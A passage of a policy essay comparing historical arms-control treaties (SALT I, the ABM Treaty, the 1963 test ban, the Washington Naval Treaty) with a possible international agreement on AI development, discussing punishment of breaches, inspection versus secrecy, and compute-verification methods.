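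The opposing view predates Dodge's paper. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) wrote that the effects of violations are "often misunderstood". The Soviet Union broke SALT II and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but neither agreement collapsed, and it went on to negotiate the INF Treaty and START with the United States. Syria's use of chemical weapons did not lead many other states to use them. An agreement that one side has broken may still supply useful information, as Open Skies Treaty flights did about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014. Egel and Vaynman favour penalties that keep the agreement in force, such as the "snap back" sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal.

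Both sides of this debate cite the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The 1972 treaty allowed radars of this kind only on the edge of the country, facing outwards, but the Soviet Union built this one about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, facing across Siberia. American officials discovered it in 1983, declared it a violation in 1985, and made progress on later agreements depend on resolving it. The Soviet government admitted the breach in 1989. Chayes and Chayes consider the violation tolerable because it did not threaten American security or the treaty's basic bargain. Dodge attributes the admission more to political change in Moscow than to American pressure.

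Dodge chose cases in which a treaty went wrong, so they cannot show how often governments overlook serious violations. The contrast between law-abiding democracies and cheating autocracies is also too sharp. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a treaty limit of 33,000, and in the 1970s it covered missile silos during work on them despite a promise not to hide them from satellites. Still, a breach can do harm even if the treaty survives. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar took six years to resolve, and both governments could tolerate the delay because one radar did not change the nuclear balance. A dispute of that length over AI would last much longer than the American lead.

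### Punishing a breach of an AI agreement

An AI agreement would face both kinds of breach. A small state that missed the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline for registering chips might lack the staff, and a fine would not help it. A leading state that secretly trained a banned model would have the means to comply and a strong reason not to. Members could offer help in the first case and punish only in the second. Unclear terms, such as the audit treaty's unstated standard of evidence, would make the two cases harder to tell apart.

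In the earlier example of two AI powers, each gains 2 a year if both hold back, and a state that cheats gets 6 while the other still holds back. Cheating for a year therefore gains a state 4 more than complying. At a discount factor of 0.95, three years of renewed racing would deter it. If the cheating went unnoticed for two years, the punishment would have to last five years.

Those results assume that both governments care about the distant future. If a government sees a one-in-five chance each year that one side will permanently win the AI race, its discount factor is at most 0.8, and deterring cheating takes four years of punishment. If the chance is more than one in three, even endless punishment won't deter cheating.

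The available punishments also differ in speed.

- **Chip supply.** A supplier can stop deliveries at once, but the cheat keeps the chips it has. If its stock would otherwise have doubled in a year, it has only about 6% fewer chips than expected after a month, and half as many after a year. The threat is also lopsided. The United States and its allies control the supply, so China could not use it against an American breach. Nor would it frighten China much if export controls already denied it the chips.
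- **Trade and other favours.** Either power could impose tariffs, stop unrelated talks or withhold promised technology. Governments can announce such measures quickly, but broad sanctions take time to hurt and also harm the country that imposes them.
- **Resumed development.** A government can lift its own ban in a day, but its companies then need months to train a model, while the cheat has a head start. They can respond faster if they keep their researchers and chips ready, but so can a company that intends to cheat.

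The threat to resume development is believable in the two-state example, because a state that holds back alone loses 4 a year. The threat is less believable from a government so afraid of losing control that it would pause whatever its rival did, as in the model by Roussel and colleagues. A less worried rival could then cheat without expecting that government to resume development in response.

Punishment works worst when one successful breach could give the cheat a decisive advantage, a lead so large that nobody can punish it afterwards. Suppose an agreement is worth 1 a year to a state, or 20 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. A successful breach is worth 100, and a failed one leaves the state with nothing. With no further penalty, the state gains by cheating if its chance of success is above 20%. At 50%, deterring it takes an extra penalty of 60 for failure. At 90%, the penalty must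 be 700, or 35 times the value of the whole agreement. If success is certain, no penalty can deter the state, because nobody will be able to impose one.

Members would therefore have to stop such a breach before it succeeded, which is why the MIRI draft allows them to disable or destroy a project's computers. They would also have to act on incomplete evidence. Downs notes that when violations are hard to confirm, governments can avoid needless retaliation by demanding stronger proof before they punish. In a tariff dispute, they lose some trade while they wait, but if a superintelligence were nearly finished, they could lose the chance to respond at all. Yet attacking a data centre that was following the rules could start a war.

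A stricter limit may make an agreement easier to enforce, although it also makes cheating more tempting. If the agreement stops development well short of dangerous models, a member that cheats has further to go before it gains a decisive advantage, and the other members have longer to stop it. A looser limit requires each state to give up less, but it may leave a cheating member only one training run away from that advantage.

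## Inspection against secrecy

Governments can punish a breach only if they detect it, and the inspections that detect breaches may also reveal other information. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also learns where the building is, how it gets its power and perhaps who else uses it.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this conflict between proof and secrecy the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control. They ask why rivals so rarely agree to arm less, when the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016 and such agreements could often achieve the same result more cheaply. Fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

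### How much openness a deal needs and how much it can bear

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may arm and another may monitor it. In each round, the monitor either offers a division of what the two states dispute or takes a costly action, such as war, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The other state decides whether to open itself to inspection, accepts or rejects the offer, and then decides whether to arm. Arming costs money and may fail. If it succeeds, the state becomes stronger and the monitor has to offer it more.

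Before the next round, the monitor may discover that the other state has tried to arm. Spies and satellites can reveal this even if the state is closed, and inspections make discovery more likely. But openness also improves the monitor's prospects in a conflict, since inspectors may learn where to strike or how weak the other side's forces are.

Without a deal, the state arms and stays closed. It stays closed to avoid helping the monitor in a conflict, not to hide the arming, which the monitor expects anyway.

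In a deal, the state agrees not to arm and the monitor rewards it with better terms. The state must be open enough to inspection that the chance of being caught arming secretly, and losing the reward, deters it from trying. But openness must not help the monitor so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. A deal that relies on inspection is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions. If spies and satellites can deter cheating by themselves, the states can make a deal without inspections.

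Suppose, to simplify, that secret arming is worth 6 to a state if nobody notices and −4 if the monitor catches it. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection reaches 60%, because the expected gain (0.4 × 6) then equals the expected loss (0.6 × 4). The deal is worth 10 to the monitor. The monitor's own intelligence gives it a 20% chance of catching a cheat, and at that level a conflict is worth 4 to it.

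| Chance of catching a cheat | Expected gain from cheating | Value of a conflict to the monitor if inspections reveal a lot | Same, if inspections reveal little |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 40% | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 60% | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 80% | −2 | 22 | 10 |
| 100% | −4 | 28 | 12 |

If inspections reveal a lot, each extra 10 percentage points in the chance of detection raises the monitor's expected payoff from a conflict by 3. Above 40%, the monitor would gain more from a conflict than from the deal, so the inspected state cannot safely allow more. Deterring violations requires at least 60%, so no level of openness works. If inspections reveal little, each extra 10 points adds only 1, and the inspected state can safely allow up to 80%. The two states can then agree on any level from 60% to 80%, but a monitor that insisted on certain detection would still prevent a deal.

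In the full model, the inspected state can also concede a larger share to keep the monitor from attacking. This fails when the two states' alternatives are worth more in total than the deal. The monitor's alternative is to exploit what it has learned, and the inspected state's is to expel the inspectors and arm. Coe and Vaynman's online appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm and inspect each other, and finds that a severe enough trade-off for either state prevents a deal.

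The model implies that the states could always make a deal if inspections gave away no useful secrets, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring state would learn of a breach quickly and could respond as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. But the model assumes that a state can make only modest progress between inspections, which may not hold for a developer that is one training run away from a decisive advantage.

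### Iraq, aircraft and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but US intelligence could not provide it. Iraq hid most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

Thorough inspections would have had to cover Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings of Saddam's meetings, officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to palaces or sites connected with the security office.

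Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The evidence that Saddam feared the inspectors is strong, but the conclusion about the war is harder to support. The United States might have invaded anyway to remove him, and Iraq's plan to rearm gave it another reason to keep inspectors out.

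Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which were too big to build in secret, but not land or air forces. Factories that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked limits on armies and air forces. The Allies had supervised Germany closely under the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French admitted this had worked.

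France therefore wanted inspections in any wider agreement, but Britain refused. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. Britain had promised to help France against a German attack, and inspectors would have shown the French how poorly equipped Britain was to keep that promise. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

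Coe and Vaynman found little support in British and American records for another explanation, that governments failed to agree because each wanted to ban offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Governments did argue about the distinction, but each described the weapons it relied on as defensive.

The talks on intermediate-range missiles in Europe failed once before they succeeded. The missiles' launchers could move at night and escape satellites, so a ban needed inspections. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". This became known as the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because the Soviets could have asked to inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The Soviet Union refused, believing that inspectors would study its other weapons. American officials eventually decided that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would expose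 their work on stealth and radar.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans found a way to inspect much less. The Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 missile in the same factory as the SS-25, which it could keep. The two looked alike from outside and had identical first stages, but their second stages differed in size, so inspectors at the factory's exit could measure the second stage with an X-ray scanner, without opening the canister. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which told the two missiles apart by the neutrons they gave off. Soviet officials remained sensitive about leaks, and later complained that the scanner's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

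Soviet leaders had also come to think that their military was using secrecy to hide incompetence more than anything an enemy could use. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would see how disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were, and "all that shame". The political leaders overruled him. Soviet negotiators later offered to let inspectors inside the missile factories, although the Americans had asked only to stand at the gates.

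This makes the case harder to interpret. Leaders who want a treaty have a reason to play down the risks of inspection, so they may have taken a milder view of the trade-off because they already wanted a deal. The scanner still solved a real problem, because checking the factory's missiles any other way would have revealed a good deal about the SS-25 to the Americans.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some of the largest arms races in history. But the figure includes all military spending in those settings, whether or not an agreement could have prevented it, so it does not measure how much arming the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose the settings for their variety, so the cases cannot be used to estimate how often secrecy blocks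 agreements in general.

### Which technologies are hardest to inspect

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies to AI a theory that Vaynman developed with Tristan Volpe, another political scientist. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver weapons. For each one, they judged how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely it is used in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look is more likely to expose unrelated information when the technology is widely used.

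Some technologies changed over time, so the 24 give 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Agreements faced few obstacles of this kind. | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft. Many agreements, with restricted inspections or none. |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Some agreements, with close inspection of nuclear plants. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, and space technology since 1970. One agreement, which members cannot properly verify. |

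The Biological Weapons Convention is the exception among the last five, as it still has no permanent system for verifying compliance. Nuclear technology is also hard to judge from outside, since a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. But states let inspectors into such plants because they reveal little about the rest of the states' armed forces.

Technologies can also become harder to inspect. Early satellites did only a few things, and American intelligence could tell what the Soviet ones were for. In 1967, states agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite and repair it could also wreck it, and both armies and businesses had come to depend on satellites. Three rounds of US–Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed.

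Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be as hard to control as the five technologies in the bottom right of the table, because a military model can look like a civilian one from outside, and both armies and companies are building AI into many systems. This is an extrapolation. Their study left out technologies that only form part of a weapon or improve it, such as microprocessors, so it did not test AI or anything much like it. The prediction also rests on only five cases, and the scores depend on the researchers' judgement.

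How much inspectors would need to see depends on the rule. To enforce a ban on military AI, they would have to work out what each model was for, which could mean examining its code and data. A cap on training compute would apply to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors would mainly need to know how much training had been done. Daley places large training clusters between missile silos and biotechnology in ease of inspection. The clusters are big industrial sites that use a lot of power and depend on a few chip suppliers, but a single cluster may serve customers, researchers and an intelligence agency.

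If a rule concerns how people use an AI model, permitted activity is hard to tell from forbidden activity, and inspection could expose secrets. If the rule concerns the amount of training, the two kinds of activity are easier to tell apart, but the computing cluster still holds other people's secrets.

A stricter rule can need less inspection. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. Spies could then have checked compliance without inspectors, but everyone would have had to give up cars and lorries. Similarly, under the MIRI halt, inspectors would not have to judge which large training runs were dangerous, because nearly all of them would be illegal, including the harmless ones.

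### How inspectors could check AI development

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors have to check both that a developer's declared computing matches its description and follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six largely independent layers of checks, based on chips, external devices and people. The table lists some components of these layers separately and adds on-site counting.

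| Method | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Number and location of chips | What the chips are doing | Usable now | Location and capacity of data centres |
| Security features in chips | Code and data that a chip runs | Work on chips that someone has tampered with | Basic versions exist, but may not stop a state | Models, code and data, if the security fails |
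| Network taps | Data passing between chips or leaving the site | Anything that avoids the tapped cables | Needs development | Models, data and customer traffic, if records leak |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Roughly how hard the chips are working | Hidden work that fits the readings | Needs development | Work schedules and spare capacity |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the declared work gives the claimed result | Undeclared work | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Models, code and data |
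| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | A breach by a small, loyal group | Usable soon, with uncertain results | Anything the staff know |
| Intelligence and satellites | Large hidden sites and some violations | Small or disguised sites | In use | Whatever the spies find |

Finding hidden data centres is the weakest part of verification, according to *How to Catch a GPU*. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The MIRI draft would require owners to declare clusters about 600 times smaller than that. Sales and company records help. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, but it matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Most of the other chips are probably not hidden, since Epoch AI looked only for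 large sites and used public sources. Even so, a low compute threshold would force inspectors to search many more ordinary-looking buildings.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* explains that inspectors could immediately start counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites. A less intrusive option is for each chip to prove roughly where it is by how quickly it responds to servers in known places. However, anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

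Inspectors then need to know what the chips are computing. A power meter reveals relatively little of the owner's confidential information, but it is also weak evidence of what the chips are doing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation an owner could run without the power record ruling it out. Using measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips, they put the worst case at 116% of the machine's declared capacity. With one schedule, the owner could hide at least 41% while using the same energy as honest work. The worst case fell to 5.9% when they assumed the tightest restrictions on the owner and let the inspectors re-run the declared work.

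Inspectors gain assurance through access, as in Coe and Vaynman's model. Even 5.9% of capacity may be too much under a strict cap. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that share could reach the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days and 10²⁵ FLOP in about three weeks. A higher cap therefore gives inspectors more time to notice a hidden run, though the run would also produce a more capable model.

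Re-running a company's work requires its code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests re-running the work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but acknowledges that one would be hard to create.

Inspectors could instead slow the links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside it but only a slow one to the outside, fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow for the data that large-scale training requires. The inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. The owner would keep its secrets but could not use those chips for large training runs, even legal ones.

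Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a breach and how loyal those people are. Both methods are also hard to confine to one subject. An engineer who explains why a training run was legal may reveal how it worked, and a foreign inspector who meets engineers has a chance to recruit them as spies.

### Proof without the secrets

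Several designs try to do for data centres what the X-ray scanner did for the Soviet missile factory. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching a device to every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The device turns each piece of traffic into a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover the original, and the foreign inspectors receive only the hashes.

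Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random and ask for the matching data. The owner sends the data to a secure facility, which re-runs the work and checks it without showing it to the inspectors. If the owner sends false data, the hash will not match. The inspectors do not need to check every record, because if one in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one.

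Each side also has to be sure that the device does not secretly favor the other. An optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the inspectors, so the owner can confirm that only hashes leave. To stop the owner from smuggling out results, the device changes the timing of messages and rewrites the parts of their headers that could hide data. The two sides jointly generate the random numbers the device uses for this, and neither has to trust a chip that the other controls.

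Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. But the device would catch stolen or undeclared results only as they left through the tapped cables. It would not find a secret data centre or directly prevent hidden computing inside the building. Re-running AI work exactly is still difficult. The owner would also have to store its traffic for as long as the agreement required, which would give spies a new target.

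Baker and colleagues think security features inside the chips could eventually leave a smaller margin for error. But both sides would have to trust the chips' designers and manufacturers. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single technique that could rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary. They designed their device to avoid this problem.

Secure chips could also let inspectors test a model without seeing its inner workings, but as with the audit treaty, passing a test would not prove the model safe. Fujimoto and Benz stress that the devices used to tell Soviet missiles apart took physical measurements that experts could check against an objective standard. AI has no equivalent measurement that would warn of harm before it happens.

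Daley warns that even a narrow check can reveal more than intended if inspectors repeat it many times. A series of confirmations that a laboratory has kept to the rules may show how often it runs experiments, and records of chip failures may show how reliable a country's computing is. Governments also have to consider what a rival with better AI could infer from stored records in a few years. If they respond by sharing less, the rival becomes less certain and asks for more access. Daley thinks the inspected state should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but it is still a conjecture that such a system can work against a hostile state.

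Privacy-preserving checks could therefore reduce the trade-off, mainly by protecting models, code and data. In the numerical example, they would move the states from the column where inspections reveal a lot towards the one where they reveal little. They would do less to protect military secrets, because inspectors must know where a data centre is before they can attach anything to it. The MIRI draft lets members attack the data centres of a state that cheats, so a register of sites would also be a list of targets. Registering a very large commercial data centre would reveal little, because satellites can already see it, but registering a military or intelligence site could reveal a great deal.

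The trade-off may also differ between the United States and China. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed state more than one with a free press and privately owned sites, which suggests that China would have more to fear. But American companies have more of the AI secrets worth stealing. A neutral inspectorate could help if it reported only whether each side had complied, although the CIA's infiltration of the UN inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust one.

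No instrument can settle how much certainty is enough. When talks on a complete nuclear test ban failed in 1963, the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering three. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements. Most privacy-preserving methods still need years of research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that closer physical access can often take their place until they are ready. Governments that want a strict agreement soon would therefore have to accept more intrusive inspections than they might need later.

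Daley considers a less demanding agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping their size. Each side would give up some secrecy in return for warning of what the other was building. Because neither would have to stop building, a state would have less to gain by cheating, and weaker inspections might be enough. But Daley doubts that the leading state would join if it expected its lead to become permanent.

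## Arms-control treaties that limited one thing and left another free

Negotiators who cannot agree on inspections can leave out whatever would need inspecting and sign a treaty on the rest. This narrowing has produced some of the best-known arms-control treaties, but it risks displacement, in which states move their competition into whatever the treaty leaves unrestricted.

Critics can easily overstate displacement, because an unrestricted activity may grow for reasons unrelated to the treaty. Suppose a treaty prevents 10 units of danger from battleships, and the danger from cruisers then rises by 8. If cruisers would have added 6 anyway, the treaty caused only 2 of the 8, and its net benefit is 10 minus 2, or 8. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so any judgment of a narrow treaty is partly a guess.

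### Nuclear tests, 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear devices in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. In October 1958 the three governments began talks on banning all tests. Supporters hoped a ban would end the fallout, slow the arms race and discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons. President Kennedy later warned that as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s.

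Distant instruments could detect most explosions in the atmosphere, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In 1959 American officials discussed 100 visits a year. By the early 1960s their usual figure was 20, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union. They later decided that 8 to 10 would deter cheating, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered 2 or 3 and would not go higher. He thought the inspectors would be spies, and wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak his country was.

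Part of the argument was based on a mistake. After a series of underground tests in 1958, US Air Force analysts concluded that small Soviet earthquakes were more common than experts had thought, so a ban would need more inspections. Their estimate was far too high, but the work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

In 1963 the governments left underground tests out of the nuclear test ban, and "the inspection issue went away", according to *The Limited Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia entry. The United States had suggested a partial ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the final talks took ten days once he accepted it.

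Kennedy still needed the Senate's approval, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated the treaty by testifying against it. In April they had argued that the United States needed to test "in all environments" to stay ahead. As with New START, the president won support for a limit by promising more of what it did not cover. The Joint Chiefs agreed to support the treaty in return for four assurances: the government would run an active underground testing programme, maintain its weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improve its ability to detect other countries' tests. The Senate then approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

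According to *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, another encyclopedia entry, the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. From 1945 through the end of 1962, the Americans and Soviets conducted about 520 tests, or 29 a year. From 1964 to 1992 they conducted almost 1,200, or about 41 a year, all of them underground. Testing never came close to the 1962 figure again, but it clearly didn't slow down over the long run.

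The treaty did little to limit weapons designers because testing moved underground. Underground tests cost more but served the same purpose, and Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty helped the superpowers develop new weapons by making these tests routine. The treaty also failed to stop China, which exploded its first bomb in 1964.

Moving the tests underground sharply reduced fallout. Ploughshares' *Keeping Nuclear Testing Underground for 50 Years* reports that people's radiation exposure began to approach natural levels. The three countries that had done most of the atmospheric testing stopped, although France and China did not sign and held about 73 atmospheric tests between them by 1980. The reduction in fallout probably saved many lives. A US government study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from the 1950s tests may have killed more than 11,000 Americans.

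Without the partial ban, the superpowers would probably have kept testing in the atmosphere for some years, since they were still deadlocked over a full one. Public protest might have forced another pause like that of 1958–61, but that one collapsed during a crisis over Berlin. The treaty may also have delayed a full ban, because fallout was the public's greatest fear, and once it had largely gone, governments were under less pressure to ban the remaining tests. They did not conclude a treaty banning all tests until 1996.

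### Battleships, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning expensive new fleets. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Americans and British could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and Japan 315,000. France and Italy accepted lower limits. With a few exceptions, the five countries agreed not to start building any capital ships for ten years. The United States abandoned 11 that it was already building and turned two more into aircraft carriers.

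The Americans had also proposed to cap the total tonnage of smaller warships. France insisted on a large submarine fleet, and Britain then refused to limit the ships it would need to hunt submarines. The delegates dropped the limits on total tonnage and agreed only that no cruiser could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches, which left each navy free to build as many cruisers as it liked.

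All five navies soon treated the 10,000-ton limit as a target and built cruisers right up to it. In 1927 the British, Americans and Japanese met in Geneva to limit cruisers and failed, mainly because the British and Americans wanted different kinds. They agreed on limits only in 1930.

The treaty shifted some building from battleships to cruisers, but this did not cancel the benefit. A cruiser could not fight a battleship, and it was much cheaper. Britain paid about £2 million for a heavy cruiser in the 1920s and about £7.5 million for the battleship *Nelson*. Britain would also have built some cruisers without the treaty, because it needed them to protect its trade routes.

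The Washington Naval Treaty let each government cancel battleships knowing that its rivals were doing the same, and it ended the battleship race for more than a decade. The powers would probably have cancelled some ships anyway, since the US Congress was reluctant to pay for them and Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy.

In return for Japan accepting the smaller fleet, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. The historian John Maurer points out in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that this gave Japan a substantial advantage close to home. Each side gained something different, as in the earlier example of trading a cap for inspections.

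### Missile launchers, 1972

SALT I, a five-year agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles but did not limit bombers or warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep 1,054 missile silos on land and 656 launch tubes on submarines, and the Soviet Union could keep 1,618 silos and 740 tubes. Either country could add some tubes if it dismantled the same number of older launchers.

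That omission mattered because a new technology, the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. A country could multiply its warheads without adding launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers allowed by SALT I | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Long-range warheads and bombs, mid-1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
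| Mid-1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| January 1981 | 9,000 | 7,000 |

The warhead counts come from the US Defense Department's annual reports. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, consider them too low, partly because they undercount the weapons available to American bombers. Even so, the trend is clear, as the two countries' combined total almost doubled in less than nine years.

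At least for a while, negotiators could have limited MIRVs by banning flight tests, which satellites and radar could observe without inspectors. Once a country had finished testing, however, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. The United States began its tests in August 1968, the month the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia. The invasion delayed the talks for more than a year, and the Americans completed their tests in the summer of 1970.

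Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, argues that President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, did not want a MIRV ban. Because Congress wanted one, the two men offered a ban in April 1970 that they expected the Soviets to reject. It would have banned testing and deployment but not production, and it required on-site inspections. The Soviets, who had yet to test a MIRV, proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. Each side's plan protected its own position. Unlike the dispute over underground explosions, this one was not really about verification, since several groups of American advisers thought the United States could monitor a ban by itself.

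Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, warned Nixon in 1969 that leaving weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". But Kissinger told senators in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last as long as the agreement, even if the Soviets deployed missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). By March 1973 he was privately predicting "an unbelievable strategic problem" if Soviet MIRVs remained unlimited. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVs in 1974. By 1978–79 it had almost 500 on land, carrying more than 3,000 warheads, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008).

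Many Americans feared that the Soviet Union could destroy about 90% of their land-based missiles in a surprise attack, using only 210 of its own. Podvig shows from Soviet records that this fear was exaggerated. American intelligence thought the improved Soviet missiles of the late 1970s would typically land within 220–280 metres of their targets, but in tests the figure was 350–400 metres. The Soviet force barely reached the feared capability in 1991. By then the United States had developed powerful new missiles in response.

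*Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020), a defence of such treaties, calls the failure to limit MIRVs one of arms control's most glaring lapses. But SALT I probably caused only part of the growth in warheads. President Johnson had approved the American MIRV programme in 1965, and the CIA saw signs of a Soviet one in 1969, so both countries would have deployed MIRVs without the agreement. The freeze on launchers made MIRVs more attractive because neither country could expand its arsenal by adding launchers.

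The freeze itself had some value. The Soviet Union had been adding some 200 land-based missiles a year during the talks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*. At that rate, it would have added 1,000 more over the five years of the agreement, carrying 6,000 warheads at six per missile. That is roughly the most the freeze could have prevented, because the Soviets might well have slowed down on their own to pay for MIRVs. The freeze also let each government plan its forces knowing how many launchers the other would have.

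### Limiting what a rival does best

A treaty may be narrow because one side wants it that way. In *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that the United States used negotiations to limit weapons in which the Soviets were strong, while it raced ahead in weapons that suited its own technology. His main example from this period is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed together with SALT I. It allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, and later only one.

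The usual argument for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is that missile defences are dangerous, because a country that feels protected may be more willing to strike first, and its rival will build more missiles to get through. Many American diplomats believed this, but Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, and his deputy David Packard did not. They expected American electronics to produce far better defences than the Soviets could build, and they wanted 12 defence sites.

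Congress stood in the way of the plan, whose first phase survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get 12 sites soon, while the Soviets, who had already started building defences around Moscow, could keep building. They therefore began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress seemed willing to fund for the United States. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites each, and the Soviets accepted the idea at once.

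When Congress then looked ready to pay for more, the Pentagon changed its mind. In 1971 it wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators spent most of a year on this demand, retreating to two for one before Nixon decided that the Soviets would accept only equality. The Pentagon kept the right to test defences at agreed ranges and to research new kinds, and it secured a clause allowing either country to leave. Officials could support the treaty whether they wanted a permanent limit or only time for American technology to mature.

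This history is better evidence of what Laird and Packard wanted than of who gained. The final limits were equal, and the United States closed its only site in 1976 while the Soviets kept theirs. Wolfsthal thinks the treaty probably saved the United States billions of dollars it would have spent trying to make an immature technology work. Congress might have refused the money even without the treaty, but refusing would have been harder if the Soviets had kept building.

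The ABM Treaty also weakened the main public argument for MIRVs, which was that American missiles needed many warheads to overwhelm Soviet defences. The United States kept deploying them anyway, because Nixon and Kissinger wanted the extra warheads for superiority over the Soviet Union.

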